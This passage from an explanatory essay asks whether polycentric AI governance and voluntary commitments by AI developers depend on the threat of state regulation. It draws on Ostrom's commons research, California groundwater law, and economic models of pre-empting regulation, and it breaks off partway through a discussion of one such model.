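# Does polycentric AI governance depend on the threat of state regulation?

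## What do "polycentric governance" and "shadow of hierarchy" mean?

Polycentric governance is rule-making by many independent centres that take account of one another, with no single authority in charge of them all. Vincent Ostrom, an American political scientist, and two co-authors introduced the idea to the study of government in 1961 to describe the cities, counties and special districts that together run a large metropolitan area. Elinor Ostrom, his wife and collaborator, applied it to fisheries, forests and groundwater in research that won her a Nobel prize in economics in 2009.

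AI governance fits this description, at least on the surface. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards follow. Some have also signed pledges at international summits. Several governments run institutes that test models, and standards bodies write technical standards. The European Union has its AI Act. In the United States, the White House issues executive orders, while states such as Colorado and California pass their own laws. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) divides AI governance into hard law, which legislatures and executives make, and soft law, such as standards and codes of conduct, which comes mostly from companies, non-profits and standards bodies.

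Many of the companies' promises are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law required when they made them. Political scientists who study self-regulation in older industries have long suspected that companies restrain themselves mainly when a government could step in and impose rules. They call this the shadow of hierarchy. Hierarchy is a state's power to impose and enforce rules without the consent of those it binds, and its shadow is the influence that possible state intervention has on people who are still governing themselves.

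### Many centres, one system

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) used "polycentric" to mean having "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They were responding to reformers of the 1950s, who complained of duplication, overlapping jurisdictions and organised chaos in American metropolitan areas and wanted to merge the many governments into one large unit, which the paper discussed under the name "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought it better to find out first whether the existing arrangement worked, and they treated relations between the centres as a question of fact. Independent governments may behave coherently enough to count as a system, but only if they take one another into account when competing, sign contracts, run joint projects or use some mechanism for settling disputes.

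Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, left much the same question open for the international bodies that deal with AI. They expected these bodies to remain fragmented for the time being, and wanted someone to monitor whether they were organising themselves or were simply inadequate.

Even the founding text, the 1961 article that Vincent Ostrom (1991) reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, describes a higher government stepping in where smaller ones could not cope. One of its examples is smog in southern California. Pasadena suffered badly from it, but no city in the region covered enough ground to control the air. Counties set up air pollution control districts, but these were also too small, and the state government took over a growing part of the work.

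It is less clear how far the definition includes a higher authority, and the texts differ on the key phrase. Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), quotes the 1961 authors as writing that the centres may turn to "central mechanisms" to resolve conflicts, but Vincent Ostrom's reprint has "mediating mechanisms". A central mechanism could well be a state court or legislature, whereas a mediator need not have any power to compel.

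By 1972 Vincent Ostrom thought that the 1961 article he had co-written had seriously neglected something more basic, the rules. *Polycentricity* (Ostrom 1972) adopts the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's definition of a polycentric order, in which independent elements adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Ostrom argued that people have to write and enforce those rules, and that any lasting social order depends on some people being able to impose sanctions on others. An order is polycentric when no single office holds the final monopoly on legitimate force. Polanyi, on Ostrom's reading, doubted that this could hold at the highest level of government, and supposed that some small group must have ultimate authority. Ostrom thought the United States constitution showed otherwise, since it divides power among branches and levels of government that can each block the others,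 and gives citizens courts in which to challenge officials.

In its original sense, then, polycentric governance includes plenty of coercion. The early evidence for it also came from governments. Elinor Ostrom recalls that the police studies she and her colleagues ran in the 1970s, in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and elsewhere, found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods across multiple indicators. This is good evidence against a single metropolitan government, but not evidence that polycentric governance can work without a state, because every one of those small departments was part of a local government with public powers.

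Her later work was on common-pool resources, such as fisheries and aquifers, which are hard to fence off and which each user depletes for the others. The people who share one are often private individuals, and the claim that they can manage it themselves is bolder than the claim that ten police departments can do as well as one. It is a claim about self-governance, which Tarko, in *Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules*, defines as a community's ability to choose the rules it lives under and to get results that most members want. It is contested whether the communities she studied managed without the state.

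### The argument with Hobbes

Elinor Ostrom's lecture names Thomas Hobbes among the sources of the view the Ostroms argue against, that self-seeking people will not secure peace unless a hierarchical government makes them comply. Vincent Ostrom reconstructs at length the two-step argument of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651).

Hobbes first imagines people with no government. They are roughly equal, goods are scarce, and each takes what he can get and defends what he has. Conflict escalates until everybody is worse off, although nobody wanted that. They can work out rules for peace by reasoning (Ostrom counts nineteen), which amount to not doing to others what you would not want done to you. But people who keep the rules while their neighbours cheat become easy victims, so Hobbes says that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He then argues that one ruler or one assembly must hold the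 sword, because a commonwealth is only as united as the power over it. This puts the sovereign above the law and answerable only to God.

Ostrom objects that people in the state of nature can talk, and might reach something better than war by talking. He also points out that an assembly cannot rule until its members agree on how to run it, so some agreement has to come before the sovereign. People who can agree on that much can also divide authority among several agents and hold each accountable.

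These objections apply mostly to the second step. One can accept that promises must be backed by force and still deny that a single authority must wield it, which is roughly Vincent Ostrom's position. The commons research also challenges the first step, because the users themselves seem to do what Hobbes thought required a sovereign.

The shadow of hierarchy matters to the theory because people offer polycentric governance as a counterexample to Hobbes. If it works only where a state stands ready to impose rules, it depends on a sovereign and is not an alternative to one. Hobbes could accept a ruler who lets merchants or fishermen run their own affairs and steps in when they fail. Part of Vincent Ostrom's case would survive even then if several governments, none of them supreme, could each threaten to impose rules.

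The question also matters in practice. A government that relies on voluntary commitments while promising never to legislate is undermining its own policy if the threat of legislation helps make those commitments work. Its approach is reasonable if the threat makes no difference.

### Legislative and executive threats

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the idea of the shadow of hierarchy in the 1990s, in work on how Western democracies make much of their policy by negotiation and little by command. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008), cite his *Games Real Actors Play* (1997) for their account of hierarchy, by which they mean legislative and executive decisions. In this introduction to a set of studies of European regulation, they ask whether self-regulation can solve problems by itself or needs those decisions in the background.

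Héritier and Lehmkuhl's notion of the shadow includes inducements as well as threats. A government can approve an industry's code, lend it public authority or pay for the meetings. The threat is more important to their argument, though, and they stress that it is a matter of probability. A company's response depends on how likely legislators are to act and on what they would do, so the threat can be strong or weak. Officials can also weaken it by disagreeing in public. When the European Commission dealt with the PVC and paper industries, its environment department favoured legislation and its enterprise department favoured self-regulation, and Héritier and Lehmkuhl conclude that this made the threat less credible.

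A legislative threat is the prospect that a legislature will pass a law if self-regulation fails. An executive threat is the prospect that an agency or prosecutor will use powers it already has. Héritier and Lehmkuhl do not treat the two separately, but one of their cases involves both. In the Florence Energy Forum, where regulators and industry worked out rules for Europe's electricity market, the Commission could propose new energy legislation or use its existing competition powers. Burkard Eberlein, who studied the forum, found that the Commission kept both options open to break deadlocks among the participants.

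The distinction matters because new laws and enforcement of existing ones pose different threats. A new law can cover almost anything, but it needs a majority that does not exist yet, and one election can end its chances of passing. An agency can open a case next week without a vote, but only over conduct that existing statutes cover, and a company's lawyers can read those statutes and estimate the risk. The two threats can also change independently, so enforcement can be vigorous while the legislature is deadlocked.

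### Emergence, compliance, survival

"Self-regulation works only under threat" conflates three claims. The threat might explain emergence (why a pledge is made at all), compliance (why those who made it keep it), or survival (why it is still in place, at the same strength, some years later).

The PVC and paper cases, which Héritier studied with Sandra Eckert, show that the first two do not always occur together. Both industries took up self-regulation under legislative pressure. PVC makers faced a possible new law, and paper makers a possible tightening of an existing one. Campaigns by non-governmental organisations mattered only for PVC. Once the schemes existed, the Commission did not monitor them strictly, impose sanctions or formally back them. The PVC scheme achieved little. The paper scheme did better, which Héritier and Lehmkuhl attribute to strong market incentives. They summarise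 the study as showing that carrying out self-regulation takes at least a weak shadow of hierarchy. That fits PVC much better than paper, where buyers and prices seem to have driven the results.

A company can end a promise without breaking it, by replacing a strict policy with a looser one and then fully complying with the looser one. An observer who checks only for breaches will find none, and so can easily overlook whether the promise survived. Héritier and Lehmkuhl suggest that the threat of a law may lead companies to sustain their efforts over time, but their cases are mainly about whether self-regulation starts and whether it is effective.

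Effectiveness is a separate question. Even if a company makes a pledge, keeps it and preserves it for a decade, the pledge can be too weak to change anything. A promise to do what the company would have done anyway is poor evidence for any of the three claims, whether the threat of regulation was rising or falling at the time.

### A strong form and a weak form

Each claim has a strong form, that there is no self-governance without a threat of state regulation, and a weak form, that such a threat helps. Different observations would count against each form.

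| | Against the strong form | Against the weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Companies make a costly pledge when no legislature or agency is in a position to act | Pledges come no more often, and are no stricter, when a law looks likely |
| Compliance | Companies keep a costly pledge although no government would punish a breach | Breaches are just as common under a serious threat as under none |
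| Survival | A pledge keeps its strength for years after the threat has gone | Companies drop or dilute pledges at the same rate whether the threat grows or fades |

In principle, one solid counterexample would refute the strong form, but its defenders can nearly always point to a state that might have acted, because every fishery near a coast and every company with an office lies in some government's territory. For the strong form to mean anything, they have to identify the legislature or agency, the power it would have used, and some sign that the people governing themselves took the prospect seriously. They also have to separate the threat of new rules from the ordinary legal background. Polanyi, as Vincent Ostrom reports, held that no market can function unless the law protects property and enforces contracts. If that counts as a shadow, nearly everything in a modern economy is under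 one, and the claim becomes true but uninteresting.

The most direct challenge to the strong form comes from areas where the state is too weak to adopt and enforce binding rules. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that researchers have consistently overlooked "functional equivalents" to the shadow of hierarchy in such areas, meaning other things that do the same job. If they are right, the strong form fails as a claim about states. A looser claim could still be true, that somebody has to be able to penalise a breach, whether a customer, a neighbour or an armed group. Vincent Ostrom would have agreed with that much. Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, cautions that statehood does more for governance than threaten regulation, so a substitute for the threat does not replace everything the state contributes.

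The weak form is harder to refute because a single exception doesn't disprove a tendency. Testing it requires a case where the threat of regulation changes while other conditions stay the same, which is rare. Public alarm moves legislators towards a bill and also moves companies to make pledges, so a rise in pledges when a law looks likely may be due more to the alarm than to the bill. The weak form could also be wrong about the direction of the effect. Outside rules sometimes weaken people's own willingness to cooperate, which is known as crowding out. If the mere threat of rules can do the same, it would leave less restraint than before.

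## Did Ostrom's self-governing commons depend on the state?

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that managed shared resources themselves, some for more than five hundred years. The users made the rules, monitored one another and fined offenders. Ostrom used these cases to argue against both those who thought only government could save a shared resource and those who thought only private ownership could. The book became the standard evidence that people can govern themselves without the sovereign Hobbes thought necessary.

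The value of Ostrom's commons as evidence depends on what the state did in each case. A state can threaten to impose rules, recognise rules that users have made, enforce those rules, or supply information that users lack. Only the threat is a shadow of hierarchy in the strict sense.

*Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of Ostrom's book, presents the view she opposed as a game. Two herders share a meadow. If each grazes half the number of animals the meadow can feed, each earns 10. If both graze as many as they like, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, he loses 1 and the other earns 11. Each herder does better by overgrazing, whatever the other does, so both overgraze and earn nothing. The herders in the game cannot talk to each other or change the rules. Ostrom accepted the arithmetic but objected that policy-makers assumed, without checking, that real herders and fishermen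 couldn't either.

### The pumping race under Los Angeles

Ostrom's best-documented case is the groundwater basins under Los Angeles, where she and Louis Weschler did fieldwork in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The basins are layers of sand and gravel that rain refills slowly. In 1985, pumping water from them cost about $134 per acre-foot (enough to cover an acre one foot deep), while imported water cost $240. The basins are worth even more as storage, and replacing the storage in one of them, West Basin, would have cost about $3 billion. But if pumpers take out more water than rain replaces, the sand eventually compacts and holds less, and seawater enters the basins near the coast.

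California law made the problem worse by combining three conflicting doctrines. People who pumped water for use on their own land had to share any shortage in proportion. Cities and water companies, which pumped water for use elsewhere, were entitled only to the surplus, with priority for the earliest users. But anyone who openly took non-surplus water for more than five years gained a "prescriptive" right, which outranked both.

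Nobody knew whether the basin had surplus water, because nobody knew how much it could yield or how much the others were pumping. A landowner who sued while surplus water remained would lose, but if he waited too long, his neighbours would already have acquired his rights. Lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

So the state was there from the beginning, and its law rewarded overpumping. This makes it hard to use the case to compare what happens with and without a government.

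### How the race stopped

Raymond Basin, a small inland basin of 40 square miles, was the first where producers stopped racing to pump water. The city of Pasadena pumped as much from it as the other thirty producers combined. From 1914 to 1923, Pasadena captured floodwater and spread it over gravel so it would sink into the basin, where the other producers could pump it too. Pumping still exceeded the basin's safe yield, the amount it can supply on average without running down, and the water table kept falling.

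In 1937 Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and the other main pumpers. The court appointed a state agency, the Division of Water Resources, as referee. Its engineers spent several years measuring how much water the basin could yield and how much each party had been taking. They confirmed that the parties were taking too much, and gave all the pumpers the same figures for the first time.

They could now either settle or let the judge apply the three doctrines, and no one could be sure who would still have water if he did. All but one of them, a water company, signed an agreement that treated all the parties as having gained rights against one another and cut everyone's pumping by the same proportion. The judge adopted the agreement as his judgment in 1944 and applied it to that company too. The company appealed and lost in the California Supreme Court in 1949. The trial court made the Division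 of Water Resources the watermaster, the official who records what each party pumps and reports breaches.

Ostrom thought the pumpers had ended the race faster and more cheaply by negotiating than they could have by fighting the case to the end. She wrote that they took the first steps "in the shadow of a court order", but also that no outside authority imposed the solution on them. That is true of everyone who signed the agreement, but an outside authority did impose the solution on the company that didn't sign.

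The pumpers in Raymond Basin did face a threat from the state, since a court could have divided the water, and they took that prospect seriously enough to settle. The threat was unusual because one of the pumpers had brought in the state by suing under existing law, when no legislator had proposed a bill and no agency had opened a case. That makes it closer to an executive threat than a legislative one. Anthony and Campbell (2011), in *States, social capital and cooperation*, write that the communities agreed to limits to avoid "draconian intervention" by the judge. That seems a little strong, because the pumpers mostly had to fear that the law was unpredictable.

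The method then spread to West Basin, on the coast. This was a harder case because the basin was much larger, no single producer dominated it, and salt water threatened the wells near the sea long before it reached those inland. After a 1944 report warned that the basin was at risk, the large producers set up a committee. It recommended a permanent association, a survey of other water sources and a lawsuit on the Raymond model, and the producers did all three. By the mid-1950s they had a working agreement and a watermaster.

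Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, describe the West Basin solution as designed mainly by the producers, with public institutions involved throughout. They compare it with an economic model by Lewis and Cowens, in which fishermen restrain themselves indefinitely without any institutions because each will overfish forever if anyone cheats once. The model assumes that everybody knows the size of the stock, communicates perfectly and at no cost, has identical interests, and sees immediately if the total catch is too high. Blomquist and Ostrom doubt that any real fishery meets even one of these conditions, but argue that institutions can bring people closer to them. For example, a court can commission a survey, and an association gives people somewhere to argue about who should pay.

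In this account, a threat is only one part of what the state provided, and perhaps not the largest. Orange County, just to the south, never litigated to define water rights and relies on a pumping tax instead. Nobody there had to settle to avoid a judge's ruling, but the state was still involved, because a district needs public powers to levy a tax.

### Villages that made their own rules

The other cases are much older. Ostrom selected them because they had lasted, the youngest for more than a hundred years.

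Törbel is a Swiss village of about 600 people whose written records of land rights go back to 1224. In 1483 the residents signed articles forming an association to regulate the high pastures, the forest and the waste land. A rule of 1517 said that no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. The rule is easy to check because the herdsmen have to count the cows anyway to divide up the cheese. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half the fine. The cattle owners elected their own officials and set their own policies at annual meetings.

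One reason to see the state in Törbel's grazing commons is that the association draws its authority from the village statutes, and the village is itself a unit of local government. The village, the canton and the federation all treat the users' organisations within them as legitimate. Anthony and Campbell give a weaker reason for seeing "an echo of the state" there. They suggest that the grazing rules may have been modelled on Swiss proportional representation, but the grazing rule is more than three centuries older than proportional elections in Switzerland.

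The political scientist Margaret McKean studied village commons in Japan and concluded that nobody outside needs to impose the regulation of a commons by force. She estimated that thousands of villages managed about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common between 1600 and 1867, and she looked closely at three of them. The headman announced the day cutting could begin, and most of the villages hired "detectives" to patrol on horseback. A detective who caught somebody could demand cash and sake on the spot, and penalties for serious offences rose as far as ostracism and banishment. One detective found thirty people, some of them heads of leading households, cutting poles too early because they thought the headman had picked the wrong date. The village settled for a donation to the school.

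The irrigated districts of eastern Spain, the *huertas*, are perhaps the most impressive of these cases, because water was scarce and stealing it could save a crop. Eighty-four farmers who shared two canals near Valencia met in a monastery in 1435 to write down their rules. Farmers there still elect the chief executive of each canal, who must farm land that it irrigates. These executives meet every Thursday outside the cathedral as a water court, where they hear disputes without lawyers and decide them on the spot.

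Ostrom estimated how often people cheated in a similar district, Castellón, from books of fines for 1443 and 1486 that the historian Thomas Glick had found. About 1,000 households each had roughly 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and the books record about 200 thefts, less than one per cent of the 25,000 chances. Guards will have missed some, but even if the true number was four times as high, people were still obeying almost all the time. The fines were usually a few pennies.

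It is hard to find a threat from the state here. Ostrom says that no external authority was present enough to play any part in enforcing the rules day to day. To explain the high rate of compliance, she draws on Margaret Levi, a political scientist who studied taxpayers. Levi argued that people pay willingly if they believe others are paying too, and that they believe this because somebody punishes those who don't. Levi usually had a ruler in mind, but in the villages the users did the punishing, through guards they could dismiss. Compliance therefore did require somebody who could penalise a breach, but that did not have to be a state.

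Ostrom says the origins of these systems are lost, so they are evidence about compliance and survival but not about how such systems begin. We would not know if a medieval lord had pushed the farmers of Valencia into their first agreement. Ostrom also picked cases that had endured, so they show that lasting self-governance is possible but not how likely it is.

### What governments broke

In Alicante, further down the same coast, the state intervened more. Farmers there took the initiative in building the Tibi Dam in 1594, which doubled their usable water. The dam passed into royal ownership in 1739, and the farmers did not get it back until 1840. They won the right to choose their own officers 25 years later, lost control again during the Spanish Civil War, and regained it in 1950. Ostrom's explanation is that a ruler can seize a large dam for revenue and power. Valencia had little worth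 seizing because its river had no dam until the twentieth century.

The Crown was always in a position to take over, which one could call a shadow. That prospect could not have encouraged good management, because the Crown took a system that worked. If the state is as likely to seize a well-run commons as a badly run one, the threat gives users no reason to run theirs well and may even discourage them from building anything valuable.

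In other places, the damage came from officials who did not notice or did not respect existing rules. In a 1980 speech, Canada's fisheries minister, Roméo LeBlanc, described fisheries as places where everybody takes what he wants from a resource that belongs to no one. *Reflections on the commons* objects that this was not true of all Canadian fisheries. Inshore fishermen in Nova Scotia had their own customs about who could fish where, which federal policy did not recognise. Anthony and Campbell count Nova Scotia, along with fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka, among several cases in which local management failed because the state would not enforce the rules that users had worked out. They also describe a Sri Lankan irrigation system that recovered with state help that involved neither threats nor enforcement. Farmers there were each taking what they could until the state sent organisers into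 the villages to get them talking, and they gradually came to trust one another and set up new institutions.

*Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom 2000) reports a study by Wai Fung Lam of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and some by a national agency. After controlling for differences in size and terrain, Lam found that the farmers' systems did better on physical condition, water delivery and crop production, although many of the government's systems had more advanced engineering. State management, at least in this form, did worse than self-governance, but the study does not show whether the possibility of a government takeover helped the farmers.

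### What the design principles ask of a state

Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from the long-lived cases, conditions that help to explain why those commons lasted. The first six are about the users: clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, a say in changing them, monitors who answer to the users, penalties that start small, and cheap ways of settling disputes. The last two are about the users' relations with outside authorities and larger systems of governance.

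The seventh principle is that outside governments do not challenge the users' right to devise their own institutions. In Ostrom's example of inshore fisheries, fishermen may be able to enforce their own rules if officials give those rules even minimal recognition. If officials assume that only they can make rules, anyone who dislikes a local rule can appeal to them to overturn it. The eighth principle is that, for resources that are part of larger systems, rule-making, monitoring and enforcement should be "nested", or organised in layers. The Spanish farmers, for example, have three or four layers of their own, which sit within local, regional and national government.

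Under Ostrom's eight design principles, the state tolerates the users' self-governance and provides some of the upper layers of governance. Neither role involves a threat, and a state that keeps threatening to replace the users' rules with its own comes close to violating the seventh principle, which protects their right to make those rules. Anthony and Campbell summarise the eight as "necessary" conditions, but Ostrom called her list speculative and said she was not yet ready to claim necessity.

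State tolerance comes with conditions, however. When the Philippines adopted a water code in 1976 that let only individuals and legal persons hold water rights, a federation of nine irrigation societies on the island of Luzon had to incorporate to protect its claim. These societies rebuild a 100-metre dam of bamboo, leaves and sand every time the river destroys it, and in 1980 their working members each gave about 39 days of unpaid labour. The societies did not need the state to enforce this work, but they did need it to keep recognizing their right to the water.

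### Four functions, and a count

In *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons* (2014), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that Ostrom never thought state action and local organisation were opposed, and often considered higher levels of government necessary for complex problems. Mansbridge lists four functions of the state. It can threaten to impose a solution if the parties do not reach one. It can provide fairly neutral information, which matters because people's beliefs about the facts tend to favour their own interests. It can provide a place to negotiate where agreements are easy to reach and enforceable. And it can help to monitor agreements and punish those who break them.

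Ostrom's 2000 paper has some simple algebra that shows why these might help. A user compares the benefit he expects under new rules, *BN*, with the benefit of carrying on under the old ones, *BO*. He will support a change only if

*BN* − *BO* > *C1* + *C2* + *C3*

where *C1* is the cost of working out the new rules, *C2* the short-term cost of adapting to them, and *C3* the long-term cost of monitoring and maintaining them. Each of Mansbridge's functions changes one side of this. A place to negotiate lowers *C1*, and help with monitoring lowers *C3*. Information can raise *BN* by showing users how much they stand to save. A threat works on *BO*: if the state will step in anyway, carrying on as before is worth less. So a threat can tip users into making an agreement, but it is one way among several of getting the inequality to hold, and where users value the resource highly and can watch each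 other cheaply, it may hold without any help.

Mansbridge says that all four functions appear in *Governing the Commons*, and the California chapter does contain all four. The table shows what the state did in the main cases, as Ostrom and the other authors describe them.

| Case | Threatened? | Recognised? | Enforced? | Informed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and West Basins | Yes, a judge could have divided the water | Yes, by court judgment | Yes, through a watermaster | Yes, through technical surveys |
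| Törbel | None reported | Yes, through village statutes | Village officials only | None reported |
| Japanese villages | None reported | Yes, as land rights passed to villages | No, villages did it | None reported |
| Valencia | None reported | Yes, from the Middle Ages on | No, the farmers' own court did it | None reported |
| Alicante | Crown took the dam | Withdrawn, later restored | For a time, by taking control | None reported |
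| Luzon irrigation societies | None reported | Yes, as a corporation | No, members did it | None reported |

Ostrom's cases do not support the claim, sometimes made, that successful commons "typically" operated under a latent threat of state intervention. She describes ten in detail, and the threat is clear only in the three Los Angeles basins that settled their water rights by negotiation. Those three are not really independent, since they are neighbours and West Basin copied its lawsuit from Raymond. The other seven are older, long-lived settings (Törbel, the Japanese villages, four Spanish districts and the Luzon federation). She mentions no threat in six of them, and in the seventh, Alicante, the state's intervention did harm.

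Ostrom's cases are good evidence that successful commons typically had a state that left them alone and acknowledged their rights. In all ten successes, some government tolerated or formally accepted the users' rules, at least for most of their history, and the cases where no government did so went badly. Someone who thinks the threat of state intervention also mattered could reply that a threat everybody takes for granted leaves no trace in the records, but in that case the records are not evidence for the threat either.

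Ostrom did not advocate stateless order. Ashutosh Sarker and William Blomquist, who worked on the California basins with her, have corrected readers who think she did. She wrote that the pumpers "used public arenas to impose constraints on themselves", which they could not have done without courts and elections. But their reliance on these institutions does not show that the commons she studied worked because a state stood ready to take them over.

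### California writes the threat into law

The threat in the Los Angeles basins arose by accident from muddled property law, but California deliberately created one in 2014, during a severe drought. Since 1992 the state had invited local agencies to write groundwater plans without penalising them for weak ones, and farmers in the San Joaquin Valley, the state's agricultural centre, had kept pumping far more water than rain replaced.

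The Sustainable Groundwater Management Act required local bodies in the more heavily used basins to form groundwater agencies by mid-2017 and to write plans that would bring each basin into balance within about twenty years. The agencies can measure pumping, limit it and charge for it. The state's Department of Water Resources reviews their plans. If a basin has no agency or its plan is inadequate, the State Water Resources Control Board can put it on probation, and pumpers must then report their pumping to the state and pay it fees. If the local agencies still do not fix the problem, the board can write an interim plan and run the basin until they do. Basins that had already settled their rights in court, including Raymond and West Basin, are largely exempt.

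Local bodies responded quickly at first, forming more than 250 agencies by the deadline and covering nearly all of the basins that needed one. This is good evidence about emergence, especially compared with the two decades in which the state had only asked. But it is not pure evidence for a shadow of hierarchy, because forming an agency was now a legal duty, which is hierarchy itself, and the act also gave local bodies powers that many of them had lacked. The threat itself is the prospect of probation and an interim plan.

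In 2023 the department found the plans for six San Joaquin Valley basins inadequate, even after the agencies had had time to revise them, and referred the basins to the board. In April 2024 the board put the Tulare Lake basin on probation, the first time it had used that power, and in September it put the neighbouring Tule basin on probation too. Growers in Tulare Lake sued, and a county court blocked the state's measures there until an appeal court overturned the order in 2025. Meanwhile, agencies in two of the other basins, Chowchilla and Kern County, rewrote their plans thoroughly enough for the board to return the basins to the department without probation.

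Most agencies did what the act required without the state having to step in, a few complied only when probation was close, and in two basins even that was not enough. The existence of the state's power to intervene did not produce adequate plans in the valley's most overdrawn basins. The prospect of its use within months seems to have done more, although Chowchilla and Kern County also had the department's written criticisms to work from, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. It is harder to say whether agencies will keep to their plans, because the most overdrawn basins have until 2040 to reach balance and the deepest cuts in pumping are still to come.

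## Why would a company restrain itself because a law might come?

The growers around Tulare Lake knew which board could take over their basin and under what conditions. A company trying to prevent a law usually knows much less, because nobody has written the law yet. Economists model the company as comparing its expected costs with and without self-restraint.

Suppose a law would cost an AI developer 100 and voluntary safeguards would cost it 30. The law has a 50% chance of passing if nobody in the industry acts and a 10% chance if everybody does. The developer can expect the law to cost it 50 if the industry does nothing and 10 if the industry acts. Acting saves 40, which is more than the 30 it costs. In general, restraint pays when

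*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the safeguards, *L* is the cost of the law, *p*₀ is the chance of the law if the industry does nothing, and *p*₁ is its chance if the industry acts.

A company's incentive to restrain itself depends more on how far restraint lowers the probability of a law, from *p*₀ to *p*₁, than on how likely the law is. If a law is 90% likely whatever companies do, they gain nothing by acting early, and the same is true of a bill that has no chance of passing. So the threat works only if legislators are willing to pass the law if companies misbehave and to drop it if they behave.

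Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluter that negotiates with a regulator, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. With only one firm, they found that some agreement always exists that both sides prefer to no agreement. A higher chance of legislation generally produces a larger cut in pollution, because a firm won't pay more to avoid a law than it expects the law to cost. If legislation is likely enough, the cut can reach the best level for society, though it may not.

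### Five developers

Suppose there are five developers, and each one that adopts safeguards lowers the chance of the law by 8 percentage points. A developer acting alone pays 30 and saves the industry 40, but 32 of that goes to its four competitors and only 8 to itself. Unless someone convenes the developers, none of them will move first, and the industry will face a 50% chance of a law that all five would have paid 30 each to make unlikely.

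A meeting isn't enough, though, because any one of the five can drop out after they have all agreed, saving 30 and losing only 8. Segerson and Miceli found that this kind of free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that free riding doesn't make agreement impossible. In their model, a regulator caps the whole industry's emissions and promises to tax every firm if the industry misses the cap. Some group of firms in the model will always meet the cap voluntarily while the rest do nothing.

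Suppose legislators will let the chance of the bill passing fall from 50% to 10% only if the five developers together do the full 150 worth of work, no matter who does it. Each developer would then be willing to pay up to 40. If all five pay 30, one can safely leave, because the other four would rather pay 37.5 each than face a 50% chance of the bill passing. If one of those four also left, the remaining three would have to pay 50 each, and they would give up. So each of the four stays, because the deal would collapse without it. The fifth pays nothing and gets the same protection. In Dawson and Segerson's version, the volunteers end up no better off than they would have been under the tax, and the free-riders get all the benefit.

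This works for emissions because one factory can cut more to make up for another. Safeguards on AI models are different, because four careful developers don't make a fifth developer's model safer. Legislators worried about the fifth model would have to insist that everybody sign. That would also give developers a reason to stay, since any that left would save 30 and lose 40, but it would let a single holdout block the agreement.

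Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) that firms can head off regulation in more circumstances if they can coordinate. They concluded that competition authorities should let industries agree on voluntary cuts in pollution. One risk is that companies meeting to discuss safety could also discuss prices.

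### Just enough to keep the law away

Maxwell and colleagues quote Herbert Phillips, technical director of an appliance makers' association, who thought that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". They make this idea precise with a model that includes the people who might demand the regulation.

The game has three stages. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see these cuts and decide whether to organise politically, which costs them something even before they lobby. If they organise, they and the firms lobby against each other over how much more the government should require. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

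Firms that want to keep the government out need to satisfy consumers just enough that organising for regulation isn't worthwhile. If organising is very hard, consumers won't do it anyway, and firms have no reason to cut anything. If it is very easy, satisfying consumers may cost firms more than fighting them, and firms may make no voluntary cuts. Maxwell and colleagues therefore conclude that public funding for consumer groups can leave both firms and consumers worse off if it makes organising so easy that firms stop restraining themselves.

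The same logic affects how strict a pledge is. Suppose the developer in the example could choose a weaker set of safeguards that costs 10 and lowers the chance of the law from 50% to 20%. It would save an expected 30 and come out 20 ahead, compared with 10 for the stronger set, so it will choose the weaker one. The harm that the safeguards prevent affects this choice only to the extent that the people who might demand a law notice it.

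Maxwell and colleagues still think that heading off regulation usually benefits everyone involved. Under their assumptions, each unit of pollution that firms cut voluntarily reduces what lobbying would later force them to cut, but by less than one unit. Voluntary cuts therefore improve what consumers could get by lobbying, so if consumers choose not to lobby, they must be better off than without those cuts. Both sides also save the cost of lobbying. The result may be worse for society than the law would have been, but consumers still prefer it because they didn't have to pay for a campaign.

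That conclusion depends on consumers knowing what the voluntary cuts are worth. Pollution can be measured, at least in principle, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a developer's safety framework has lowered the risk from its models. A framework that merely looks thorough might satisfy people just as well. The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* suggest that people are easily satisfied, since fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules, most strongly when every company in an industry had joined.

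### A likelier law can mean less restraint

The models so far suggest that pledges should get stricter or weaker as a law becomes more or less likely. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, lists several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, showed that this isn't always true, even if the threat is the only reason companies act.

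Their model has an industry, a green group and a regulator. If the group pays for a campaign, the regulator proposes a law, which passes with some fixed probability. The industry can act first, and if it does enough, a campaign is no longer worth its cost and the group stays out.

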